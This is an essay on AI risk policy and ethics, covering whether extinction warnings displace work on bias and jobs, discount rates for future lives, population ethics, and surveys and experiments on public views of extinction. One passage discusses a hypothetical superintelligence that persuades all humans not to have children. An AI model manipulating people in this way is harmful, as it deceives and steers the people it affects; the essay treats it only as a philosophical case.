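Loss of control, the danger at the centre of many extinction warnings, gets about as little attention in the collection as inequality and jobs. Weapons and mass harm get somewhat more than discrimination. But the collection counts failed proposals the same as enacted laws, and it mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as those against discrimination. Because the figures are totals for six years, they also can't show whether the division of attention among these topics changed after the warnings of 2023.

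State governments have paid even less attention to catastrophe. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined all 18 reports that US state AI committees had published. Discrimination appears in 61% of them and privacy in 44%. No report mentions AI pursuing its own goals, and fewer than one in five mentions cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. The reports emphasise AI's benefits most. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed the committee came from industry and three from civic groups. If anything displaced current harms from the committee's report, it was more likely enthusiasm for AI than fear of extinction.

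The forum reviewer found mixed evidence in national policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came soon after the warnings, yet it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month fits the distraction claim better, because three of its four discussions of risk dealt with dangers related to extinction. The organisers had said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

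Britain's AI Safety Institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025, when it also changed its name. The timing suggests that something other than attention to catastrophe caused the change, though it may look like the clearest case of crowding out. The Independent reports that when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded the institute in 2023, he gave it a remit that ran from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Worry about extinction was near its height at the time. The institute dropped bias more than a year later, in the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI in Paris.

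Fortune (2025) likened the minister's message to calls to stop being risk-averse about AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took a new partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign of a turn towards military and security uses. Growth and national security therefore explain the change at least as well as fear of extinction does. But the government kept the catastrophe work. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) still lists risks "from the models themselves" among the institute's concerns. A minister who has to cut something may find it easier to cut work on bias than work on a possible catastrophe.

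In the United States, protections against catastrophe and against current harms came under attack together. Migineishvili and colleagues describe how the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's policies, which it saw as barriers to innovation. The administration also proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Congress rejected. The ban would have applied to state laws on both frontier models and biased hiring software.

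Environmental policy has a longer record, but the evidence is ambiguous. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and some people ask whether climate change has drawn attention away from it. Santosh Harish, whom the reviewer cites, thinks it hasn't. He says rich countries took up climate change after they had cleaned up their air, and poor countries never forgot about pollution. The share of deaths due to air pollution has fallen in rich and middle-income countries over three decades, but it might have fallen faster without the climate debate. AI also differs from the rich countries' experience because warnings of catastrophe became prominent before governments had brought its current harms under control.

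### Whether current harms delay work on catastrophe

Attention to current harms could also take resources from preventing catastrophe. Nature's editors wanted less discussion of catastrophe, and if legislators took that advice, testing of frontier models might come later. The 18 state committees did not mention loss of control, which is consistent with this effect, but also with their members never having heard of the problem or thinking it was the federal government's responsibility.

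Hoes and Gilardi's data could help show whether reading about bias lowers concern about extinction, because one of their groups read only about current harms. Their article reports effect sizes only for the catastrophe headlines, but they have made the data public.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They found that public searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. But parents who want chatbots kept away from their children might be satisfied with an age limit, and legislators might then think they had dealt with AI. The later votes of legislators who first took up AI because of chatbots and children would show whether they more often go on to support rules on catastrophic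 risk or stop at child safety.

### A study of budgets and bills

The forum reviewer came to think that distraction matters much less than the size of the risks. Almost anyone would prioritize preventing everyone's death within a few decades if the chance of it were real, say above 10%, even if other work suffered somewhat. A negligible risk deserves no attention whether or not it distracts. But governments have to divide their budgets while forecasters still disagree about the risks, so it would help to know how large the distraction is.

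A study could record every AI grant from several dozen foundations, month by month, and compare spending before and after sudden rises in attention to catastrophe. It would also need to compare foundations that took up the extinction debate with similar ones that ignored it, because spending on current harms might have grown anyway. Suppose the first group raised its spending on current harms from $100 million to $120 million, while the second went from $100 million to $140 million. The first group would then have spent $20 million less than expected, even though its spending grew. If the second group had reached only $110 million, the debate would seem to have added $10 million to the first group's spending.

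Spring 2023 alone is a poor test because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, eight days before the open letter calling for a pause. Any later change could be due to the product rather than the warnings. Researchers would need to study several surges in attention to catastrophe, including some that did not follow a major release.

There are too few federal documents to test whether attention to catastrophe displaces laws on current harms. Hung and colleagues' 87 documents on discrimination average about seven every six months, and chance alone would move that number by two or three. To detect a 20% fall reliably, researchers would need to study a period in which they expected about 200 documents. State bills are more promising, since states had passed more than 131 laws on AI by 2024 and consider many more than they pass. Researchers could also compare successive drafts of each bill to see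 whether sections on discrimination were removed when sections on catastrophe were added.

An experiment would give clearer evidence about cause. Researchers could offer a random third of state legislators a briefing on catastrophic risk, another third a briefing on current harms, and the rest nothing. They would then count the AI bills each group sponsored on each topic over the next two years, to test whether drawing attention to either topic reduces legislation on the other. To study talent, they could follow people who narrowly won or narrowly missed places on AI safety fellowships, and see how many of those who missed out went to work on current harms instead.

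The result could change how a regulator ranks policies. Suppose each $100 million spent on preventing catastrophe took $10 million from audits, and that $10 million then did nothing useful. If an audit programme returns $4.30 per dollar, as estimated earlier, the loss would be $43 million. Shulman and Thornley's package returns $103 million per $100 million spent if it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so subtracting $43 million would make it fail the cost-benefit test. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 points, it returns $515 million and would still pass easily.

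## How much future people should count

Even a regulator who knew exactly what audits and model tests achieve would have to decide how much moral weight to give future people. There are two main reasons to give them less. The first is that their lives come later. Giving them less weight for that reason alone is called pure time preference. The second is that most of them will never exist if humanity dies out, in which case perhaps nobody has lost anything. That question belongs to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist.

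### Discounting later lives

Governments compare benefits at different dates by using a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, explain the formula behind the official guidance in Britain and Germany, which goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

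**discount rate = δ + η × g**

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. Growth therefore makes a later dollar less valuable, because whoever receives it will probably be richer. Since growth doesn't make a later person's life less valuable, only δ matters when lives are at stake.

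Small differences in δ have enormous effects over centuries. The table compares policy A, which saves 1,000 lives this year, with policy B, which cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million, at four values of δ. The calculations assume ten billion lives a century for a million years.

| Pure time preference per year | Weight of a life in 100 years | Weight of a life in 500 years | All future lives, as an equivalent number of present lives | Value of B in present lives |
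|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100 trillion | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 100 billion | 1,080 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% | 20 billion | 280 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 10 billion | 180 |

B does more good than A only if the rate is below about 0.11% a year. Two advisers who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about the policy because one uses 0.1% and the other 0.2%.

Ramsey thought the right rate for discounting future wellbeing was zero, since each generation's wellbeing should count equally. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the modern debate, compared time with space, pointing out that nobody thinks an injury matters 1% less for each mile between the victim and the person who caused it. Distance in time often comes with things that do matter, such as greater wealth or less certain effects, but people should count those things directly.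 *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* (Tarsney 2017) examines the ethical and economic arguments for discounting and concludes that using a discount rate to assess climate policy is misleading.

A Roman official in the year 26 who discounted future lives at 1% a year would have let more than 400 million people die in 2026 to save one Roman. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject a constant rate of 1%, though not necessarily every form of discounting.

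### Partiality and impatience

The best-known ethical defence of discounting starts from partiality. Most people think parents may put their own children before strangers. If each generation is closer to its children than to its remote descendants, perhaps it may give those descendants less weight. Mogensen reports in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?* that the economist Nicholas Stern, who favours a rate of pure time discounting (δ) close to zero, called this the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some traction".

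Parfit objected that partiality might justify giving smaller benefits to distant people, but not inflicting grave harm on them. He also thought that concern should level off instead of shrinking towards nothing, because people owe something even to complete strangers. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, answers these objections and then identifies further limitations of the argument, which he thinks largely disappear when a decision concerns the whole global community, as one about extinction would.

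Whether concern for future people levels off matters more than how fast it falls at first. Suppose the weight of a life falls by 1% a year for about 460 years and then stays at 1% of the weight of a present life. The 100 trillion future lives would still count as much as about a trillion present ones, and policy B would be worth about 10,000 lives, ten times as much as A. Even with a floor of 0.1%, B would narrowly win. On these numbers, a defender of partiality can resist the longtermist conclusion only if concern for remote generations falls almost to zero.

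Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that moral concern for future wellbeing should decline over time, appealing to equality and special duties, among other considerations. Both work at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which shows that people can work on preventing extinction without accepting the longtermist view that wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs.

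Partiality also doesn't match distance in time well. A British voter may feel closer to her great-grandchildren than to a stranger living in Peru today. If closeness determines weight, she should give some future people more weight than some present ones, and no single yearly discount rate can express that.

Another defence of discounting is that most people are impatient, and an elected government should perhaps respect that. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) accepts part of this argument. If someone would rather have a pleasure this year than in eight years' time, anyone who thinks satisfying preferences is good has a reason to let them have it sooner. But favouring the present over the year 2500 benefits some people and disadvantages others, so an individual's impatience about their own life gives no such reason to discount someone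 else's.

A democrat can reply that a government needs the consent of the people who pay for its policies. That is a good reason not to impose unlimited sacrifices on them. But people who are not yet born cannot vote against a discount rate, and the need for consent doesn't show that their lives matter less.

### The non-identity problem

Suppose a government lets automated systems entrench inequality, and as a result most people in 2200 are poorer and less free than the people who would otherwise have lived then. The policy also changes which jobs people take, where they live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after enough generations an entirely different set of people exists. If those people have lives worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, because without it they would not exist.

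Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Most people feel sure that the policy was bad, but struggle to name anyone it made worse off. On an impersonal view there is no puzzle, since the better policy would have led to better lives, whoever lived them. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so the policy's effects in 2200 are no objection to it.

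Defenders of person-affecting views can accept this result. Alternatively, they can say that everyone has a right to certain conditions of life, and that a policy wrongs people if it brings them into existence without those conditions. Or they can compare the inhabitants of 2200 as a group under each policy, whoever they turn out to be. The last two replies keep the ordinary judgement but give up the idea that a bad outcome must leave some particular person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

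This is a problem for both sides of the dispute about AI. Many people who put present harms first also warn that biased systems will entrench inequality for generations, and on the strict view most of that later inequality harms nobody. Longtermists hope the danger of a permanent dictatorship will persuade people who see no loss when future people are never born. But if the dictatorship's subjects in 2300 would not otherwise have been born and their lives are worth living, the strict view gives no objection on their behalf. Anyone who cares about lock-in but not about lost future lives needs a view in between, such as one that compares how well future people would live, but only when some population will exist either way.

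### Every theory has a cost

Most people think a couple has no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy. They also think it would be wrong to have a child whose life would contain nothing but suffering. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry.

On the simplest theory that fits the asymmetry, miserable new lives are bad and happy ones have no weight. Suppose the future holds 100 trillion lives and 1% of them are miserable. The trillion miserable lives count against the future, the other 99 trillion count for nothing, and painless extinction would be an improvement. Few people who accept the asymmetry want that conclusion. They can avoid it by saying that happy lives can offset miserable ones but can't make the future better than neutral, but then a wonderful future is no better than one with no people.

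Giving happy lives no weight leads to another difficulty. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child whose wellbeing is 60, or the same child with a wellbeing of 80. If a new life makes the world neither better nor worse, having no child seems exactly as good as either of the other outcomes. Those two should then be equally good, but the child is clearly better off at 80. To avoid this contradiction, someone who holds the view has to say that one outcome can be neither better nor worse than another without the two being equally good.

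The impersonal view also has a well-known problem, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. In the view's simplest form, the best outcome is the one with the highest total wellbeing. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have the same total, one trillion, as 100 trillion people with a wellbeing of 0.01 each. Adding one more person to the second group makes it the better outcome, even though every life in it is barely worth living.

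He also showed that this conclusion is hard to avoid. If ten billion people have lives at 100, adding ten billion others, living somewhere else with good lives at 50, harms nobody, so it hardly seems to make the world worse. Moving all 20 billion people to 80 then raises the total, the average and the degree of equality, which seems a clear improvement. If both judgements are right, 20 billion people at 80 are better than ten billion at 100. Repeating the two steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

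| What counts | Loss from good lives that never begin | An unwelcome implication |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who already exist | None | Ruining the world for people born in 2200 is no worse for anyone who counts |
| Miserable new lives, but not happy ones | None | Painless extinction would be an improvement |
| Total wellbeing | The full value of those lives | A vast population with lives barely worth living can be best |
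| Average wellbeing | None, unless those lives would raise the average | If everyone is in agony, adding people in slightly less agony is good |
| Only wellbeing above a fixed level | The value of those lives above that level | Adding one miserable person can be better than adding many with modestly good lives |

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no theory can satisfy a short list of requirements that each seem hard to deny. Showing that longtermism leads to the repugnant conclusion therefore does not refute it, since its rivals have implications about as hard to accept. The same is true of counterexamples to person-affecting views. A counterexample can still change the mind of someone who had not noticed what their theory implies. People can also ask which of their conflicting intuitions they have most reason to trust. For example, readers assessing the repugnant conclusion have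 to judge a population that nobody can imagine, while the judgement about the child at 60 and 80 concerns one person.

### Whether extinction is bad beyond the deaths

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if it killed 8 billion people. They disagree about whether the state that follows makes the outcome any worse.

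Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was far greater than between the first and second, because survivors could rebuild and humanity could have a long future. Torres calls positions like this "further-loss views". On what Torres calls an "equivalence view", extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves, so the last 1% of deaths matter only as much as any others. Pro-extinctionists also regard the deaths as bad, but think a world without people afterwards would be better than one with them.

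These positions differ most clearly in cases where nobody dies early. Torres imagines a superintelligence that uses good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist who finds no coercion or suffering in this scenario has no objection to it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime.

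Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and still wants strong measures against extinction. People find it hard to grasp very large numbers of deaths, so they may underestimate how bad the process of extinction alone would be. The victims might also suffer in a way that victims of smaller disasters do not, because they would know that nothing and nobody they cared about would survive them. This position gives a regulator much the same reasons to act as counting only people alive today would.

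Further-loss views need not make extinction astronomically bad. Some count losses that do not grow with the number of future people, such as the end of science and art or the fact that no one would remember the dead. If policy B cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, it saves 80 present lives in expectation, so it matches policy A only if the further loss is about 11.5 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. Someone who thinks the further loss only doubles the badness of the catastrophe should still choose policy A, even though they believe extinction is uniquely bad.

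Part of the case for pro-extinctionism is factual. Torres describes an "empirical pessimism" based on how much suffering there is now, including about 1.2 billion people in acute poverty and 735 million who are malnourished. Evidence on whether people's lives are getting better and whether most people are glad to be alive could strengthen or weaken that argument. It would not change the mind of a philosophical pessimist such as Schopenhauer, who thought existence was bad however well a society was doing.

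### Priority for people already wronged

Rejecting the value of unborn lives is not enough to justify putting victims of present injustice first. On Torres's view, a death caused by an asteroid counts the same as a death caused by a negligent company. Giving victims priority requires a separate premise, that someone who wrongs others must make up for it before doing good elsewhere.

Unlike most claims about the future, the claim avoids the non-identity problem, because the people Robodebt wrongly pursued already exist and can say how the scheme harmed them. The problem does affect some claims about older injustices, since the descendants of slaves would not exist if slavery had never happened.

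If a state should give priority to people it has wronged, the effect on policy depends on how strong that priority is. If it only breaks ties, it will rarely matter to a regulator. If each victim counts for several times as much as anyone else, the choice of policy depends on the exact multiple. Suppose policy A saves 1,000 victims and policy B cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in a million. B saves 8,000 present lives in expectation, so A comes first only if each victim counts for more than eight other people. If B cuts the risk by only 1 in 100 million but 100 trillion future lives count fully, each victim has to count for more than 1,000 other people for A to come first.

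The strongest version puts every debt of justice before any other aim. A state that accepted it would have to compensate the last victim of a faulty benefit system before spending anything to stop a new system from harming a million people. Most people would want an exception for preventing future wrongs in that case, and someone can then argue that recklessly building dangerous AI is also a wrong to be prevented. A defender of strict priority could answer that the state committed the first wrong itself, though this answer is weaker when a private company caused the harm.

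### What economists and philosophers recommend

Surveys can show what people would accept from a government, but a majority can be mistaken about morality, as majorities once were about slavery. Experiments can also reveal that a judgement depends on the wording of the question, which is a reason to trust it less.

Drupp and colleagues asked 627 economists who had published on discounting for values to use in assessing public projects with effects more than 100 years ahead, and used replies from 197. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, and 38% of respondents chose a rate between zero and 0.1%. But the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest answer was 8%.

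In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) put the same questions to philosophers. They found only 46 with relevant publications. Of these, 29 replied and 15 gave at least one numerical answer. One philosopher wrote that it is acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to those "nearer and dearer to us". Another did not believe in discounting for time at all.

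| Median answer | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| How fast extra money loses value (η) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Overall discount rate recommended | 2% | 2.4% |
| Weight of a life in 500 years, at the median δ | 8% | 69% |

The two groups nearly agree on the overall discount rate. Putting their median values for δ and η into Ramsey's formula, with growth of 1.6% a year, gives about 2.1% for both. The philosophers care more about later generations, but also more about inequality, and they expect later generations to be richer. In the climate model that Nesje and colleagues used, these differences cancel out, and both sets of values limit warming to about 1.4°C by 2100.

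They would not cancel out in a decision about extinction, because only δ applies to lives. Policy B is worth about 1,400 present lives at the philosophers' median rate, which makes it better than policy A, but 280 at the economists' median rate, which makes it worse. A regulator who heard that the experts agree on a discount rate of about 2% could easily miss this.

The philosophers' median is fragile because only 14 of them gave a figure for δ. Some of the economists' figures combine a judgement about how much future people matter with an allowance for catastrophe. One economist wrote that the rate should reflect a catastrophic risk of "0.2% or so" a year, which comes to about 18% a century. That allowance is a forecast that future people may not exist, so better evidence about the risk should change it. A new survey could separate the judgement from the forecast by asking how much a life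 in 2500 would matter if it were certain to exist.

### Whether the public thinks extinction is uniquely bad

Few members of the public agree with Parfit when they first consider his question. The survey figures that Shulman and Thornley cite come from *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, in which Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. Those who did then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. People who chose the second judged extinction uniquely bad.

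Schubert and colleagues randomly gave people different versions of the question. The table shows what share of 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States judged extinction uniquely bad, leaving out those who ranked the outcomes differently.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
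| It kills people, with a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants enjoy a near-perfect future | 77% | 67% |

The versions with zebras and sterility suggest that people focus on the victims when a catastrophe kills humans, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance. The reminder was a few sentences explaining that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. It more than doubled the share in both countries.

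Schubert and colleagues think more people might agree with Parfit if they reflected more carefully. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder gave only considerations that support Parfit's view. Another group could have read that no one would be left to miss the future, or that people who never exist cannot suffer a loss. If that message lowered the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad as much as the original raised it, the experiment would show that opinions are easily changed rather than that reflection leads people towards longtermism.

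Describing the future as near-perfect changes the facts of the case as well as the emphasis. A person can consistently think that losing a mediocre future matters little and losing a wonderful one matters a great deal. In a separate American sample of 183, people who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse. Forecasts of how good life will be could therefore change some people's priorities without changing their values.

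The researchers also questioned 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. Without prompting, 86% of those who ranked the outcomes as expected judged extinction uniquely bad. This judgement may lead people to work on the problem, or they may learn it from their colleagues. Surveying people before and after they join the field would help distinguish between these explanations.

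### Judging it bad and putting it first

People who change their minds about how bad human extinction would be may not change their priorities. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed Americans and Chinese people for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). About two-thirds of each sample thought extinction within the next century would be bad, and 6–9% thought it would be good.

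How important people considered preventing human extinction depended on how the question was asked. In one American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and above transport and car crashes. People also disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about where to rank any other issue.

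This was not because people thought extinction very unlikely. The median American put the chance this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. But they said the chance would have to be 30% and 40% respectively for prevention to be the top priority.

Coleman and colleagues then tried two ways of changing these views. In the first experiment, half of the 1,000 American participants began by saying how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question first lowered the median chance of human extinction at which they would prioritize preventing it from 20% to 9.5%. But when they divided limited resources between extinction and other issues, on a scale from −3 to +3, their average answer was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for the other participants, a difference that could easily be due to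 chance.

In the second experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Most learned to do it correctly, and the researchers told them to use the method in their later answers. The training had no effect on their priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

These results count against the hope that a lesson in expected value will lead the public to adopt longtermist priorities. They do not show that people have considered the argument and rejected it. Participants may have doubted that spending would reduce the risk by much, or thought that people suffering now have a stronger claim. The untreated groups in the two experiments answered very similar questions, but their average priority scores differed by about 1.2 points (0.54 and −0.68), so something else about the surveys affected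 the scores far more than either lesson did.

The rankings are still useful to a regulator as a warning that voters may support some spending to prevent extinction but object if it visibly comes out of health care. The median American in the first survey wanted the world to devote 11% of its income to preventing extinction, but respondents didn't have to say what they would give up. A survey that specified the tax or the cut to other spending would be a better guide to what they would accept.

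### Giving something up for a later group

Economic games test whether people will give up money for those who come after them. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues put people into groups of five, with each group representing a generation. Each group shared a pool of 100 units worth money, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance that another group would follow.

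When members decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But in the 18 games that reached a second generation, only four pools had survived, and none lasted to the fourth generation. When each group voted and everyone had to take the median amount, all 20 pools lasted until the games ended.

Much of the difference is arithmetic. If 68% of people cooperate, the chance that all five members of a group do so is about 15%, but the chance that at least three do is about 81%. Binding votes also reassured people that others would not take advantage of them, and 88% then voted for a fair share or less, which raises the chance of a cooperative majority to about 99%. In simulations based on the players' choices, most pools collapsed within 15 generations when the vote bound only three of the five members.

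Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, asked people to pay into a fund that would benefit only later groups. The contributing groups seldom raised enough unless members could punish one another, and punishment only partly solved the problem.

The voting experiment is encouraging for binding rules on AI companies, since a few reckless firms could endanger everyone even if most were careful. It is much weaker evidence about longtermism. The later players were real people who could lose money, so nobody had to decide whether an unborn person can lose by never existing. The sacrifice was also small, and the wait was far shorter than 500 years.

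People also care which future people will benefit. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two studies with 1,393 and 1,781 people, the second involving Japan and China. Participants chose sustainably more often when they believed that later members of their own group would benefit, and chose more selfishly when the other group would benefit. This fits the partiality argument better than it fits a constant discount rate. It also suggests that voters might pay to protect their own country's future while giving little weight to everyone else's.

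### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

*Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes a game by Kamijo and colleagues in which students made decisions in groups of three. In some groups, one member played an "imaginary future person" who spoke for later generations, and these groups acted more sustainably than the others.

A town could try a similar method by asking some groups of residents to plan as if they were living there in 2060 and others to speak for the present. A trial with only a few small groups would show that a town can use the method, but it couldn't reliably measure the size of the effect.

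People who change their minds after speaking on behalf of those living in 2060 may have noticed interests they had overlooked, or may just have played the part they were given. An AI regulator could help find out which by running a larger trial with three kinds of citizens' panel. Members of the first would speak as residents of 2100, members of the second as people whom an automated system had wrongly accused of fraud, and members of the third as themselves. Everyone would divide the same budget between audits and model testing, then divide it again privately a month later, after hearing the other panels' arguments.

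If each panel favoured the people it had represented and the differences disappeared within the month, the roles would have had little effect on participants' considered views. If most participants from all three panels ended up giving more to one programme than ordinary citizens do, the regulator would have evidence of what the public might support after hearing both sides. A philosopher could still reject the result. Participants representing residents of 2100 would also have to assume that such people will exist, so even a unanimous verdict wouldn't settle whether it would be a loss if they never did.

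## Whether the disagreement is about facts or values

Koçak and colleagues found that guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, disagreed about existential risk from AI mainly over causes and forecasts, and much less over values. They used language models to analyze what guests said about the risks of AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Their study is the largest test of an idea like the common claim that longtermists and present-focused critics disagree because they have different values, so more research cannot bring them together.

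### What podcast guests disagree about

Two models separately broke each guest's arguments into premises, including some unstated ones, and a third compared the results and wrote a final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

The researchers then compared every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same guest. This produced 9,182 pairs on existential risk. For the 7,526 pairs whose conclusions were incompatible, they used models to find the premises on which the two arguments clashed. They counted a clash as a root if it did not depend on another clash.

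For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks people can manage the danger by building AI gradually, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. The models identified seven disagreements between them, including three root disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether people can rely on finding countermeasures when the first failure might leave no chance to try again.

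The table shows each type's share of the roots, with its share of the premises in brackets. If guests were equally likely to disagree about every premise, the two figures would match.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
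| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitions | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

On existential risk, values make up a smaller share of the root disagreements, those that don't depend on other disagreements, than of the premises. Including the dependent disagreements raises the share to about 16%, almost exactly the same as among the premises. Guests often clash over values because they already disagree about something else, and better evidence could remove some of those clashes.

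On AI companionship, by contrast, values made up a larger share of all clashes (33.4%) than premises did (25.6%), but with only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare, the difference could easily be due to chance. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, reports that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute her figure, but he prefers real human contact and doesn't want AI to replace it.

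### Optimists are not the present-focused camp

The study sorted speakers by whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about a risk, not by what they wanted governments to do first. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely may want strict rules on biased software, or no rules at all. The optimists on existential risk include four speakers who argue that AI's real danger is that it worsens bias, fraud and inequality, and ten who see no credible path to superintelligence soon. The adversarial collaboration between forecasters also traced most of the disagreement among its participants to forecasts and worldviews, but it too chose them by their estimate of the risk.

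The method can miss arguments about priorities. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, said that talk of controlling superintelligence distracts from immediate problems such as lost jobs. The models paired this with the economist Paul Krugman's conclusion that automation today is no different in kind from earlier shifts. They classified the two conclusions as incompatible but identified no conflicting premises, because Krugman was discussing whether jobs were disappearing, while Ng was discussing which problems deserve attention.

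A comparison of Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio suggests that a better sample might show a mix of causal and value disagreements. Both men expect automation to eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are causal: whether everyone will share the gains, and whether new jobs will appear without new policies. The other two concern values, including whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent help for the people it harms. Koçak and colleagues consider this even split unusual, but present-focused critics raise much the same question about urgent help for people harmed by AI.

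Guests left 42.5% of their value premises unstated. The models inferred these by assuming that each argument made sense, but other values might have fit the argument equally well. The study also counts every root equally. Two officials might disagree about five causes and one value, and their choice of policy might depend only on the value.

Researchers could run a more direct test by applying the method to essays about what AI regulators should fund first. They could then show each writer the premises the models found and ask which ones, if false, would change the writer's ranking.

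### Belief and attitude

In *Facts and Values*, the philosopher Charles Stevenson (1963) gives a reason to expect that values would matter more in such a test. He separates disagreement in belief, where two people cannot both be right, from disagreement in attitude, where they cannot both get what they want. When a union demands higher wages and a company refuses, they may disagree about the cost of living and the company's profits, but they are arguing because the union wants the raise and the company opposes it.

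In Stevenson's view, people's attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant. In a wage dispute, if the company points out that wages were much lower fifty years ago, the union will call this true but irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's mind about the raise. Similarly, an official who puts compensating victims first may ignore a better estimate of extinction risk but want a list of victims the state has not yet paid.

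The argument also ends when both sides' attitudes agree, even if some of their beliefs still differ. For example, a company can grant the raise and still dispute the cost of living.

Stevenson thought two people could share every belief, reason without error, and still want different things because of their temperament, upbringing or social position. He was apparently denied tenure for concluding that reason may be unable to resolve some ethical disputes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. He still saw some use in assuming that full agreement on the facts would end every dispute, because people who assume this keep looking for the facts they disagree about.

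### How much evidence is enough

Values can also affect how much evidence people demand. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggest that the two camps may differ in how much scientific uncertainty they tolerate and in how probable a danger must be before they want governments to act.

Suppose an official must decide whether to require an expensive safety test, and thinks that skipping a necessary test would be *k* times as bad as requiring an unnecessary one. The official should require it if the chance that it is necessary is above:

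**1 ÷ (1 + k)**

Suppose one official thinks that ignoring a real risk is 99 times as bad as acting on a false one, and another thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. The first would act if the chance that the risk is real were above 1%, and the second only if it were above 50%. A study that put the chance at 5% would persuade the first official, while the second might complain that the evidence was too weak. They would appear to disagree about the quality of the study when they really disagree about how much worse one mistake is than the other.

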